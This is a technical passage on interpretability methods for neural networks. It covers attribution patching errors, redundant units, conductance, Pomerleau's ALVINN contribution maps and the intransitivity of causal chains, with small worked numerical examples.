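Kramár and colleagues identify two situations in which attribution patching overlooks important units. One is saturated attention, where the weights an attention head gives to tokens are close to 0 or 1. These weights barely respond to small changes, even if the real patch would redirect the head to another token. Kramár and colleagues address this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using derivatives only for the rest of the network.

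Derivative-based estimates can also fail when a unit's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers nearly cancel. If these effects are 10 and −9, the true total is 1, but overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% reduces the estimated total to 0.1. Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking that layer's contribution to the derivatives each time, and average the sizes of the resulting estimates. They then check the units with the largest estimates by patching them.

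### How accurate are the estimates?

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared attribution patching with real patches on 14 combinations of language model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects in each case, they divided the average error by the range of the true effects. The result ran from 7% to 69%, and was highest for fact completion when one token of the prompt had been swapped for a random one. In one case, attribution patching ranked the attention head with the seventh-largest true effect 27th.

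They trace most of the error to curvature, meaning that the derivative changes as the activation moves from h to h + δ:

error = ½ × δ² × (second derivative of the output) + a remainder

In the squared-output example, the second derivative is 2 and δ is −1, so the correction is +1 and the estimate becomes exact. The correction depends on the curvature of the whole network above the unit. The curvature of the unit's own activation function had almost no correlation with the network's curvature, and using the activation function's curvature instead made the errors worse.

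Correcting an estimate takes one extra backward pass per component. For a name-completion task in Llama-3.1-8B, the correction reduced the error from 20% to 8%, and splitting the patch into five smaller steps reduced it to under 4%. But the single-step correction more than doubled the error on the same task in a smaller model, Pythia-410M, and it hardly helped with completing facts. It would also not change the estimate for a layer of max(0, z) units, because their second derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it doesn't exist.

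*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) evaluates the derivative halfway between the two activations, which gives estimates close to the effects of real patches. In the squared-output example, y is 0.5 at the midpoint, so the derivative is 1 and the estimate is again exact. When a test set contains every pair of inputs in both directions, the ordinary estimate's average error is about twice the midpoint estimate's and has the opposite sign.

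Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that attribution patching's estimates for many components are off in the same direction on a given prompt. They therefore patched a small sample of neurons, added the sample's median error to all the unmeasured estimates, and used the rest of their 256 patches per layer on the neurons with the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates.

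They also used errors from earlier prompts to correct their estimates of each attention head's average effect over new prompts. This cut the error by 75% to 79% on fact completion in two models, but raised it by 52% on name completion in one of them. A correction learned on one set of prompts therefore needs checking before use.

The accuracy of attribution patching is hard to predict from a network's design. Nanda suspected that layer normalization, a step that rescales all of a layer's activations together, caused much of the error. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) removed it from GPT-2 and found that the estimates did not improve. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared the estimates with real patches in two models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The estimates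 closely tracked the real patches in GR00T N1.7 but not in π0.5. These results support Nanda's advice to use attribution patching to generate hypotheses and then test them by other means.

### When either of two units is enough

Patching one unit at a time can mislead even when the effect is measured perfectly. Suppose units a and b are both 1 and feed a unit that computes k = min(1, a + b). Setting either one alone to 0 leaves k at 1, and the derivatives of k with respect to a and b are also zero. Every method described so far would therefore find no effect for either unit, even though setting both to 0 reduces k to 0.

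Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has several causes, each of which would have been enough to produce it. In Mueller's example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have shattered it. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, neither rock is a cause. Interventions on single units rely on the same definition. (Mueller also argues that this kind of dependence need not carry over from one link of a chain to the next.) He expects overdetermination to be common in networks because a layer contains many neurons acting at once, some with similar effects, and because networks often still work after heavy pruning. If some kinds of information are stored more redundantly than others, searches that test one unit at a time will systematically miss the more redundant kinds.

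Mueller argues that a unit's partial effect can be tiny when the receiving unit is near saturation, and that researchers usually discard effects below some threshold. This answers a possible objection that effects in a network are matters of degree, so each unit should still show a partial effect. He concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that the effects of several causes are often additive.

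Some attention heads are known to have little effect until another head is removed, and then to compensate for part of the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that these backup heads restore about 70% of the lost effect. The remaining 30% is usually large enough to reveal the original head's role, but the backup's role isn't apparent until the original is removed.

One remedy is to patch in both directions. If a and b start at 0, switching on either one raises k to 1, so the test detects both units. For a unit that needs both inputs, such as max(0, a + b − 1), switching on one input when both are 0 has no effect, but switching one off when both are 1 lowers the output from 1 to 0. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise choosing the direction with care, and Mueller recommends using both. Patching in both directions can still fail if a unit switches on when at least two of its three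 inputs are on, because changing one input has no effect when all three are on or all three are off.

The analyst then has to change several units together. There are too many possible sets to test them all, so Mueller suggests a greedy search that builds a set one unit at a time. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes a study of a translation model with 48 attention heads. The researchers removed the head with the smallest effect, measured the remaining heads again, and repeated. They kept 21% of the attention parameters, and translation quality stayed within 0.15 BLEU points of the original. Measuring again is essential because removing one unit can change the effect of another. In the min(1, a + b) example, b has no effect until a is removed, and then it has the full effect. But the choice to remove a first is arbitrary, and it attributes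 the whole effect to b.

### Measuring joint effects

A simple measure of how two units or groups of units act together is

interaction = effect of removing both − (effect of removing one + effect of removing the other)

*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) applies this to medical language models, removing attention heads and a selection of important neurons, separately and together. In AlphaMed-8B, the separate effects added up to 7.628, and the joint effect was 1.806 (24%) smaller. In the other models, the joint effect differed from the sum by at most 0.36, a difference the paper does not interpret without replication.

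The shortfall in AlphaMed-8B could mean that the heads feed the neurons, so that removing either breaks the same chain. The paper interprets the shortfall as redundancy between the heads and the neurons, but the sign is ambiguous. If either of two units is sufficient, removing one has an effect of 0 and removing both has an effect of 1, so their interaction is 1 − (0 + 0) = +1. If both units are necessary, removing one or both has an effect of 1, so their interaction is 1 − (1 + 1) = −1.

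Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025), in *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, look for larger groups. They reduce each neuron to +1 (on) or −1 (off) and write the output as a weighted sum of products of neurons. For two units of which either is sufficient, the sum is

output = 3/4 + a/4 + b/4 − ab/4

The analysis assigns a weight to each unit and another to the pair. It detects a and b, which removal alone would miss, because it covers every combination of the units being on or off. When those combinations are equally likely, the squared weights equal the variance components that Sobol's method computes.

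Not every combination of activations occurs in practice, so Reing and colleagues count only the combinations found in the data and discard neurons that duplicate others. They applied the method to one layer of a language model trained to classify the emotion in a sentence, and it returned groups of up to four neurons. They then changed neurons on 6,400 sentences, setting active ones to zero and inactive ones to their mean. Changing at least one of the groups altered the classification 32.4% of the time. In one sentence about a horror podcast, changing neuron 700 alone altered the classification, but changing it together with neurons 436 and 744 did not.

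Such mismatches between single neurons and groups occurred in only 0.96% of cases. The experiment shows that joint effects exist in this model, but changing single neurons nearly always gave the same answer as changing groups. The 32.4% is hard to judge without the figure for random groups of neurons.

Variance-based indices can also take hidden units as factors. If a and b are independent and each is on half the time, each has a first-order index of 1/3 and a total index of 2/3 for min(1, a + b), so both units appear to matter. But if a and b always have the same value in the data, each has a total index of zero, as x1 and x2 did when they were always equal. In that case the total indices, like single ablations, don't show that the redundant pair affects the output.

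Sadeghyan and Asadi (2018), in *MS-BACO*, used total indices to prune classifiers that began with 50 hidden neurons. A neuron with a high index can still duplicate another, so they also measured the correlations between neurons, and a search algorithm used both measures to choose which neurons to keep. Averaged over 12 datasets, it kept 6.06 neurons and classified 90.1% of test cases correctly. Without either measure, the same search kept 6.38 neurons and classified 89.6% correctly, so the measures added little to what the search achieved alone.

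Standard variance-based methods vary the factors independently, but hidden units in the same network rarely vary that way. If h1 and h2 varied independently in the example network, the variance of y would be 2/9 + 2/9 = 4/9, and each unit would account for half of it. The actual variance is 1/2. The extra 1/18 arises because h1 and h2 are both computed from x1 and x2 and tend to move in opposite directions when x2 changes.

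## How can the two relations be joined into one account of a unit?

Explaining what a hidden unit does in a network requires knowing both which inputs change its activation and how its activation affects the output. Neuroscientists call the corresponding properties of a neuron its receptive field, the part of the stimulus that affects its activity, and its projective field, the set of connections it makes with neurons at later stages of processing.

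Lehky and Sejnowski (1988), in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, proposed the name "projective field" after training a network to work out the curvature of simple shaded surfaces. The network's units developed receptive fields that closely resembled those of certain neurons in the visual cortex. Researchers commonly believed these neurons detected edges or bars, and nobody had connected them with shading. A unit can therefore look like an edge detector while its network measures curvature. Lehky and Sejnowski concluded that a neuron's function is difficult to work out from its receptive field alone.

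### Two maps and their product

*Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (Pomerleau, 1992) turned this advice into a measurement. Pomerleau's system, ALVINN, used a neural network to steer a van from camera images. After less than five minutes of training on a human driver's steering, it could drive the van at up to 55 miles per hour. On a 140-meter test stretch at low speed, one network kept the van an average of 6.9 centimeters from the center of the road, compared with 5.7 centimeters for the person who trained it.

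The network's input is an image of 30 by 32 pixels, or 960 brightness values. These values feed four hidden units, which feed 30 output units. Each output unit stands for one steering direction, from sharp left to sharp right. The activation function is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, so a hidden unit's activation can be negative, unlike the activations of h1 and h2.

Pomerleau first tried to interpret the weights by eye, which worked for some units. One had positive weights from a road-shaped area on the left of the image and to the outputs for a sharp left turn, so it evidently detected a road on the left and favored steering toward it. Other units' weights had a visible structure but no obvious purpose. He also could not tell from diagrams of the weights how the four units worked together.

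He therefore varied the position and orientation of the road in the image, which reduced the factors from 960 to two. For each combination, he recorded the hidden unit's activation and looked up its weight to the correct output, meaning the output for the direction in which the van should steer. Then he multiplied them:

contribution to the correct output = activation × weight to the correct output

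The weight is part of the unit's projective field, and it varies across the map because different roads have different correct outputs. For one unit whose purpose wasn't clear from its weights, the results were roughly as follows:

| Road in the image | Activation | Weight to the correct output | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the left or heading left | Positive | Positive | Strongly positive |
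| Near the middle, heading almost straight | Negative | Negative | Positive |
| Far to the right, needing an extreme right turn | Negative | Negative | Slightly positive |

This unit's activation suggests that it detects roads on the left. Its contributions to the outputs show that it also supports driving straight ahead, because a negative activation times a negative weight is positive. The unit helped activate the correct output for a large fraction of the possible roads and almost never inhibited that output.

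Pomerleau counts this as an advantage of activation functions that can go below zero, because a unit can then contribute at both extremes. However, the sign of the contribution depends on where zero falls in the unit's range. Suppose the unit's activation is −0.8 and its weight is −0.5, so its contribution is 0.4. We could rescale the unit to run from 0 to 1, double its weight to −1, and add a constant of 0.5 to the output unit. The network would behave exactly as before, but the unit's activation would now be 0.1 and its contribution −0.1, which the constant brings back up to 0.4. The "two negatives" therefore show that the correct output gets more support than it would if the unit were at the middle of its range.

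### Units that suppress wrong outputs

Pomerleau then added up the contributions of all four hidden units in a network trained on a single-lane road. The sum was positive for every position and orientation, so the correct output always came on. Only units 1 and 3 made the sum positive. Units 2 and 4 lowered the correct output on almost every road. This was puzzling because training would normally shrink the weights of units that only hurt performance.

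Unit 2 was active for a wide range of roads, which is compatible with almost any function. Its role became clear from the hidden units' contributions to a wrong output, the one 15 places away from the correct one. Units 2 and 4 were crucial for keeping this output off, especially on roads that called for a shallow turn, where units 1 and 3 did little to suppress it. The van steers in the wrong direction if a wrong output is the most active, so the network has to suppress wrong outputs as well as activate the correct one.

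This explanation depends on studying the right output. An analyst who looked only at the correct output would have concluded that half of the hidden units were harmful. Pomerleau reports contributions to only one wrong output for each road, so the maps don't show whether the same two units also suppress the other 28.

The method also exposed gaps in training. One network, trained on a stretch of road with straight sections and right turns but no left turns, strongly suppressed the correct output on roads that required a left turn. A network trained without any turns failed on sharp turns in both directions. Pomerleau notes that neither failure would have been easy to spot in the weights. A map of the correct output's own activation was enough to reveal both, without an analysis of hidden units. The contributions of the separate units then help to find where in the network the failure comes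 from.

He also notes that the method needs a task with continuous factors that the analyst can vary smoothly. Road position and orientation are unusually convenient in this respect. A network that reads handwritten characters has to ignore where a character is on the page, so varying its position would reveal little. For such tasks, he suggests first grouping inputs that produce similar hidden activations. In a hypothetical example, b, d and h fall into one group and g, p and q into another, so the analyst might suspect that the network uses a character's vertical center of mass. The analyst could test this by distorting characters to move their center of mass. Pomerleau and Touretzky later presented the method at a robotics conference in *Understanding Neural Network Internal Representations through Hidden Unit Sensitivity Analysis* (1993).

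### The chain rule as a sum over units

For the example network at (1, 0.5), Pomerleau's product gives contributions of 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 for h1 and 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5 for h2, which add up to the output of 1. These figures don't show how much of each contribution comes from x1 or x2. The method also assumes that each hidden unit connects directly to the output, so that a single weight describes its effect. In a deeper network, a unit's effect passes through further layers and can change with the input.

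For small changes, the chain rule of calculus solves both problems. It gives the derivative of the output with respect to a factor as a sum over the units hj in a layer:

∂y/∂xi = Σj (∂y/∂hj × ∂hj/∂xi)

Each term in the sum is one unit's input-to-activation relation multiplied by its activation-to-output relation. The sum includes every route from the input to the output unless a connection skips the layer, in which case that connection's effect adds another term.

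With the derivatives already calculated for the example network at (1, 0.5), the chain rule gives

∂y/∂x1 = 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0

∂y/∂x2 = 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 2

Near this input, h1 − h2 = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2x2, so the result is correct. There are again two negatives, because raising x2 lowers h2 and lowering h2 raises y. But this time both are rates of change, so shifting a unit's activation by a constant doesn't affect them. Doubling the scale of h2 would double one derivative and halve the other, leaving their product unchanged.

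The same calculation works for any number of factors and units. The analyst multiplies the Jacobian of the output with respect to the hidden layer by the Jacobian of the hidden layer with respect to the input. This product sums over all the hidden units, and summing over only some of them gives the output's sensitivity to each factor through those units alone.

### Conductance

Derivatives have the same drawbacks here as for single units, and averaging them along a straight line from a baseline b to the input x, as integrated gradients does, is again a remedy. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, apply the chain rule at every point on that line and call the result conductance:

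conductance of h for xi = (xi − bi) × average of (∂y/∂h × ∂h/∂xi) along the line from b to x

The average is an integral over the line, which software approximates with a limited number of evenly spaced points. A unit's total conductance is the sum of its conductance over all the factors. Adding up the conductance for one factor over all the units in a layer gives that factor's integrated-gradients score.

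Take (0, 0) as the baseline for the input (1, 0.5). Both hidden units are on all the way along the line, so the derivatives don't change and the averages are easy to calculate. For x1 through h2, the conductance is (1 − 0) × (−1 × 1) = −1. The full set is

| | Through h1 | Through h2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| x2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The grand total equals the change in y from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. This property, completeness, holds for any layer that all the routes pass through. The table therefore accounts for the whole change, even though x1's two contributions cancel to zero.

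Completeness also separates conductance from simpler scores. The activation of a max(0, z) unit is never negative, so it can't show that h2 lowers the output. Multiplying the activation by the derivative gives the right sign here, but added constants can make the size of the product wrong, as they can when the analyst multiplies inputs by derivatives. If the output is max(0, h − 1) and h is 1.1, this score is 1.1, whereas the conductance from a baseline of 0 is 0.1, the same as the output.

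Conductance can also detect redundant units that ablation misses. In the earlier example k = min(1, a + b), with a and b both at 1, removing either unit alone has no effect. If both units rise together from a baseline of 0, k increases until each reaches 0.5, then stays at 1. The derivative with respect to each unit is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the rest, so each gets a conductance of 0.5. But each also gets 0.5 for max(0, a + b − 1), where both units are necessary, so conductance doesn't show whether one unit would have been enough.

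### How the baseline affects the result

Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline for image networks and a zero embedding for text. The choice matters because a contribution always explains a difference from the baseline. Using (−1, 0.5) instead of (0, 0) gives the example network a very different table:

| | Through h1 | Through h2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
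| x2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The output is also 0 at this baseline, so the change to be explained is still 1. The whole change now goes to x1 rather than x2, because x2 has the same value at the baseline and at the input. Both tables are correct, but the first breaks down the output's change from its value at (0, 0), and the second breaks down its change from its value at (−1, 0.5).

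The totals for h1 and h2 didn't change. Both units are off at both baselines, and y is a weighted sum of them, so each total is the unit's weight times its rise in activation. If h1 were already on at the baseline, its total would change as well. At (0, 0.5), for instance, h1 starts at 0.5 and its total conductance is only 1.

The result can also depend on the route from baseline to input. Suppose we start at (0, 0), raise x2 to 0.5, and then raise x1 to 1. While x1 rises, h2 stays off until x1 passes 0.5, so x1 contributes 1 through h1 and −0.5 through h2. On this route x1 and x2 each get a total of 0.5. Using the straight line is also a choice, though it treats the factors evenly.

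Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2019), in the conference version of *How Important Is a Neuron?*, consider a shortcut that ignores the layers below the hidden units. It treats the hidden activations as if they were the network's inputs and draws a straight line between their values at the baseline and at the input. They object that the scores of the hidden units may then disagree with those of the factors. Adapting their example, let one unit compute x1² and another compute x2, and let the output be the square root of the first times the second, which is x1 × x2 for positive inputs. Between (0, 0) and (1, 1), integrated gradients gives x1 and x2 half each. The first unit depends only on x1, so it should get half as well, and its conductance is indeed 1/2. The shortcut gives it 1/3. (The paper prints 2/3, having dropped a factor of one half.)

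Dhamdhere and colleagues also prove, for a simplified setting, that any scoring method with three reasonable properties must average derivatives along a path or a mixture of paths. The properties are completeness, a score of zero for units that don't affect the output, and scores that combine in the same way as the functions they explain. The proof doesn't single out conductance, and they say that would require another condition.

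The amount of computation depends on how much detail the analyst wants. Finding the total conductance of every unit in a layer takes one backward pass per point on the line, since the analyst can record how much each activation changes between points and multiply that change by the output's derivative with respect to the activation. Dividing a unit's total among the factors takes further passes for that unit. Both calculations are now routine, and Captum, a software library for PyTorch networks, includes conductance for individual neurons.

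### Does conductance find the important units?

The main experiment tested whether units with high conductance for a class of images could identify that class. Dhamdhere and colleagues used an Inception network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and treated each filter as one unit by adding up the conductances of its neurons. They chose four sets of five classes: dog breeds, types of water vessel and two random sets. For each class, about 30 images served to score the filters and 20 to test the result. They picked the filters with the highest scores, trained a simple linear classifier on those filters alone, and measured its accuracy. The same procedure with three other scores gave the following accuracies over all four sets:

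| Score used to pick filters | 5 filters | 10 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 68.9% | 81.6% | 87.8% |
| Activation × derivative | 56.9% | 76.0% | 84.4% |
| Internal influence | 48.5% | 62.2% | 72.5% |
| Activation | 46.5% | 48.5% | 60.5% |

Internal influence is the average derivative of the output with respect to the unit, and it leaves out how the unit responds to the input. Conductance did best overall, with its largest lead when only a few filters were used. It also ranked first on a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they require, with 86.6% from five filters against 80.6% for internal influence. With 20 filters, the four methods were within about two points of each other.

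However, this experiment tests selectivity, meaning whether the chosen filters carry information about the class. A filter could carry that information without the network using it. Ablation tests more directly whether the network uses a filter, and the 2018 version of the paper includes such a test. On 100 photographs, Dhamdhere and colleagues removed the ten filters with the highest conductance, one at a time. The drop in the predicted class's score had a correlation of 0.79 with conductance, 0.49 with internal influence and 0.07 with activation. Its correlation with activation times derivative was higher still, at 0.92.

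They dismiss this last figure as an artifact, arguing that removing one filter at a time is much like taking a derivative. That is true, but it also means that ablation and conductance measure different things. As the min(1, a + b) example shows, a redundant unit can have high conductance even though removing it has no effect. Activation times derivative is also zero in that case, so this simpler score is probably the better choice for predicting the effect of removing one unit.

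The evidence for conductance is clearer when several filters are removed. On average, removing the 3.7 filters with the highest conductance, out of the network's 5,484, was enough to change its prediction, and only three of the 100 photographs needed more than ten. Removing the top ten filters ranked by internal influence changed the prediction for only five photographs.

Conductance can also be divided among the words of a sentence, which gives a fuller account of a unit. In a network that rates the sentiment of reviews, Dhamdhere and colleagues found three filters through which the words "not good" had a large effect on the output for "this is not good". They then ran about 4,000 other sentences through the network and listed those for which these filters had high conductance. Many contained a negation or a weakened statement, such as "if not memorable", though the lists also included some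 errors. The filters for "not bad" responded to negation more consistently. The lists support the conclusion that certain filters handle negation, but they can't show how often the filters miss a negation.

### Contributions of groups of units

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) define a unit's contribution much as Pomerleau did, as the combination of its receptive and projective fields. They calculated contributions for the channels of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on 50,000 photographs. They normally used integrated gradients from a hidden layer, with ten steps and the predicted class's score as the output.

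Contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations at every layer examined, which means many active channels had little effect on the prediction. In early layers, a channel with large positive contributions at some positions in the image tended to have large negative ones at others. This link weakened in later layers. The activations don't show this pattern because they are never negative in this network.

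To find channels that act together, Melander and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder to express each image's contributions as a sum of a few recurring patterns, which they call modes. When they did the same with activations, the resulting modes matched the network's classes less closely than the modes from contributions did, especially in the middle layers. Part of this difference arises because contributions are calculated for the score of the image's predicted class, so they carry information about the class that the activations lack.

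Their ablation tests are better evidence. Removing 2% of a layer's channels, chosen from the two modes most relevant to the class "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Across the 1,000 classes, modes from contributions identified the necessary channels more reliably than modes from activations. The same held for a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them as tokens, although ablation was less effective overall in that network.

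The approach would probably have missed ALVINN's units 2 and 4. The modes use only positive contributions, and the output is the predicted class's score. A channel that suppresses the other classes can be essential without raising that score. Melander and colleagues mention negative contributions as a possible extension, and their method can also be used with other outputs, such as the network's overall uncertainty about the class.

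They also trace each mode back to the image. For each pixel, they sum ∂y/∂hj × ∂hj/∂xi over the chosen channels and multiply the result by the pixel's value. In the example network at (1, 0.5), choosing h1 alone gives 1 for x1 and 0.5 for x2, and choosing h2 alone gives −1 and 0.5, as in the conductance table for the baseline (0, 0). For two modes related to violins, the resulting maps highlighted features such as shiny wood and hands, including in photographs of other things. According to the paper, the values in such a map add up to the mode's contribution. With plain derivatives, added constants can again make the sum wrong.

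In the last application, Melander and colleagues analyzed three-layer networks that predict how retinal cells respond to natural scenes. Some hidden units in these networks closely match recordings from real cells whose data were not used in training. A retinal cell's receptive field, measured as the derivative of its predicted response with respect to the image, changed from moment to moment depending on which modes were active. Sometimes it had the familiar center and contrasting surround, and at other times it was oriented or textured. A single fixed receptive field would therefore describe such a cell incompletely. The decomposition provides hypotheses about which cells cause these changes, but experiments on real retinas would have to confirm them.

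### Building a graph layer by layer

The products so far join an input to an output through one hidden layer. Step-wise sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation through every layer and records the result as a graph of units. The analyst starts at an output, takes its derivative with respect to each unit in the layer just below, and keeps the units with the largest derivatives. Each of those units then takes the place of the output, and the process continues down to the input. (Attribution graphs for language models have a similar structure, with learned features among the nodes.)

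The earlier unit k = max(0, h1 + 2h2) can serve as the output. At (1, 0.5), the edge from h1 to k has strength 1 and the edge from h2 to k has strength 2. The strengths of the edges into h1 and h2 are the entries of the hidden layer's Jacobian. Multiplying the strengths along each path from a factor to k and adding the products gives the same derivatives as the backward pass, 3 for x1 and −1 for x2.

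Storing edges instead of paths keeps the graph manageable. In a network with ten hidden layers of 100 units, there are 90,000 edges between the hidden layers but 10²⁰ paths from the first layer to the last. Even 90,000 edges are too many to read, so the analyst has to discard most of them, which can introduce errors. If the analyst keeps only the stronger edge into k, the graph contains h2 but not h1. The effect of x2 then appears to be −2 instead of −1, because the discarded path contributed +1.

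The result also depends on how the analyst measures strength. By derivatives, h2 is more important to k than h1. But if we multiply each derivative by the unit's activation, h1 contributes 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 to the value of k and h2 contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1, so an analyst would keep different units under the two measures. As before, the derivative is the better choice for finding out what would change k, and the product is better for explaining why k is 2.5.

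A graph built from one image describes only that image, and its paths stop at any unit that is off. To describe a class, the analyst builds graphs for many images and keeps the units and edges that recur. This reveals parts of the network that several classes share. But two units that appear in most of the graphs may seldom appear together, so a path in the combined graph may not exist in the graph for any single image.

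## When do two true links fail to make a chain?

Even when the input changes a hidden unit and that unit changes the output, the input can have no effect on the output.

This happens in the example network at the input (1, 0.5). Lowering x1 from 1 to 0.8 lowers h1 from 1.5 to 1.3 and h2 from 0.5 to 0.3, so x1 affects both units. Changing either unit alone changes y, because y = h1 − h2. But y stays at 1, because 1.5 − 0.5 and 1.3 − 0.3 are equal. As in the chain-rule calculation, the effects of x1 through h1 and h2 cancel, leaving y = 2 × x2 near this input.

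The cancellation doesn't last if x1 keeps falling while x2 stays at 0.5:

| x1 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Once x1 drops below 0.5, h2 is off and can't fall further, so nothing offsets the fall in h1. Whether x1 affects y therefore depends on where x1 starts and how far it moves.

### Variance shares don't combine

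On its own, x1 explains 40% of the variance of h1 and 40% of the variance of h2, but none of the variance of y. At a fixed x1, h1 averages (1 + x1)²/4, and h2 has the same average because positive and negative values of x2 are equally likely. The average of y is therefore 0 at every x1, so the first-order index of x1 is 0.

At a fixed x2, the average of y is (1 + x2)²/4 − (1 − x2)²/4 = x2, which has variance 1/3. The variance of y is 1/2, so the first-order index of x2 is 2/3. The remaining 1/3 is interaction, so the total index is 1/3 for x1 and 1 for x2. The interaction arises because increasing x1 raises y when x2 is large and positive, and lowers it when x2 is large and negative.

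Changing one sign in the network produces very different indices:

| | h1 | h2 | h1 − h2 | h1 + h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index of x1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Total index of x1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| First-order index of x2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| Total index of x2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.09 |

The indices of the hidden units are the same for both outputs. If the analyst varies h1 and h2 independently, each unit also accounts for half of the output's variance in either network. No formula that uses only these shares could give the right answer for both networks. Variances are averages of squares, so they lose the signs that determine whether two effects add up or cancel. The chain rule can combine derivatives because they keep their signs.

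### The hiker and the bomber

Philosophers call this problem a failure of transitivity. One event counterfactually depends on another if it would not have happened without the other. C can depend on B in this way, and B on A, without C depending on A.

Hitchcock's *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs* (2001) discusses a counterexample from an early draft of Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation*. A boulder rolls toward a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker would not have ducked without the boulder, and would not have survived the boulder without ducking. But survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because the hiker would have been safe if it had never fallen. The boulder has opposing effects, as x1 does at (1, 0.5), because it endangers the hiker but also prompts the hiker to duck.

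A chain can also fail without any cancellation, as in another of Hitchcock's examples. A dog bites a bomber's right hand, so he presses the detonator with his left. The left-handed press depends on the bite, and the explosion depends on the press, but the bomb would have gone off without the bite. The bite only changes which hand he uses, and the bomb explodes whichever hand presses the detonator.

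The same can happen in a network. Suppose a later unit computes m = min(1, h1). At (1, 0.5), h1 is 1.5 and m is 1. Lowering x1 to 0.8 changes h1, and ablating h1 to zero changes m, so both links pass their tests. But lowering x1 to 0.8 only reduces h1 to 1.3, which leaves m at 1. An analyst who tests the first link with a small edit to the input and the second with an ablation can easily conclude, wrongly, that the edit changes m. Patching h1 to 1.3 would have shown that m doesn't change. In the original network, however, the same patch lowers y by 0.2, so it doesn't show that the effect of x1 on y cancels out.

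### Halpern's conditions

Halpern, in *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive*, works out when a chain is safe. Take a factor A, a unit B and an output C on a particular input, and suppose that B depends on A and C depends on B. Then C depends on A if there is some new value a′ for A such that

1. setting A to a′ gives B some value b′, and
2. setting A to a′ and B to b′ gives C a different value from before.

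Halpern proves that this condition is both necessary and sufficient. For the chain from x1 through h1 to y at the input (1, 0.5), changing x1 to a′ = 0.8 gives h1 = 1.3 but leaves y at 1, so this value does not meet the condition. With a′ = 0, h1 is 0.5, h2 is 0 and y falls to 0.5, so y does depend on x1. If the analyst considers only values of x1 from 0.5 to 1, no a′ meets the condition and the two links do not make a chain.

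The test is exact but saves no effort. Changing A to a′ already changes B to b′, so applying the test means running the network on the changed input and checking the output.

Halpern also gives two conditions that together guarantee a chain and don't require knowing the final result:

1. For every value that B can take, some value of A produces it.
2. B lies on every path from A to C.

The bomber example violates the first condition, because nothing the dog does stops the bomber from pressing the button. The hiker example violates the second, because the boulder threatens the hiker directly as well as making the hiker duck. In the example network, h1 violates both. It violates the first because, with x2 at 0.5, no value of x1 raises h1 above 1.5, although h1 reaches 2 on other inputs. It violates the second because x1 also affects y through h2. Yet lowering x1 to 0 still changes y. Halpern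 acknowledges that a chain can hold without these conditions, since effects along several paths needn't cancel.

### How often do chains break in real networks?

Mueller argues that dependence in neural networks is usually not transitive, because Halpern's conditions are unlikely to hold. Each neuron receives input from many others, so a single input can rarely determine its activation. A neuron also rarely lies on every path, because the number of paths grows quickly with the number of layers.

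These observations show that two true links don't guarantee a chain, but they don't show that chains usually fail. Halpern's exact test also holds the rest of the situation fixed, so A doesn't have to control B by itself, only make a difference to B that carries through to C. Halpern suspects that people think of causation as transitive because it is transitive in typical settings.

Perfect cancellation between paths is probably rare with learned weights. It occurs in the example network because the weights match exactly. If y were h1 − 0.9 × h2, its derivative with respect to x1 at (1, 0.5) would be 0.1 instead of 0. But Mueller's concern also covers partial cancellation, where A strongly affects B and B strongly affects the output, yet A barely affects the output. The usual threshold for small effects would exclude a nearly cancelled effect from the results, just like a fully cancelled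 one.

Kramár and colleagues provide some evidence of strong cancellation in language models. They compared a unit's total effect on the output with its direct effect, the part that doesn't pass through later components. For two important units that attribution patching had missed, the direct effects were 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effects, so the indirect effects cancelled about 81% and 92% of the direct effects. That failure is why these units drew attention. Among all units with any direct effect, the median ratio of direct to total effect was 0.77, so such strong cancellation isn't typical.

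### A whole layer as a bottleneck

Mueller suggests that chains would be transitive if they passed through a causal bottleneck, a point that all the information must go through. Single neurons, attention heads and features are unlikely to be bottlenecks, but the whole activation vector of a layer can be one. In the example network, this vector is the pair (h1, h2), and x1 can't affect y without changing the pair.

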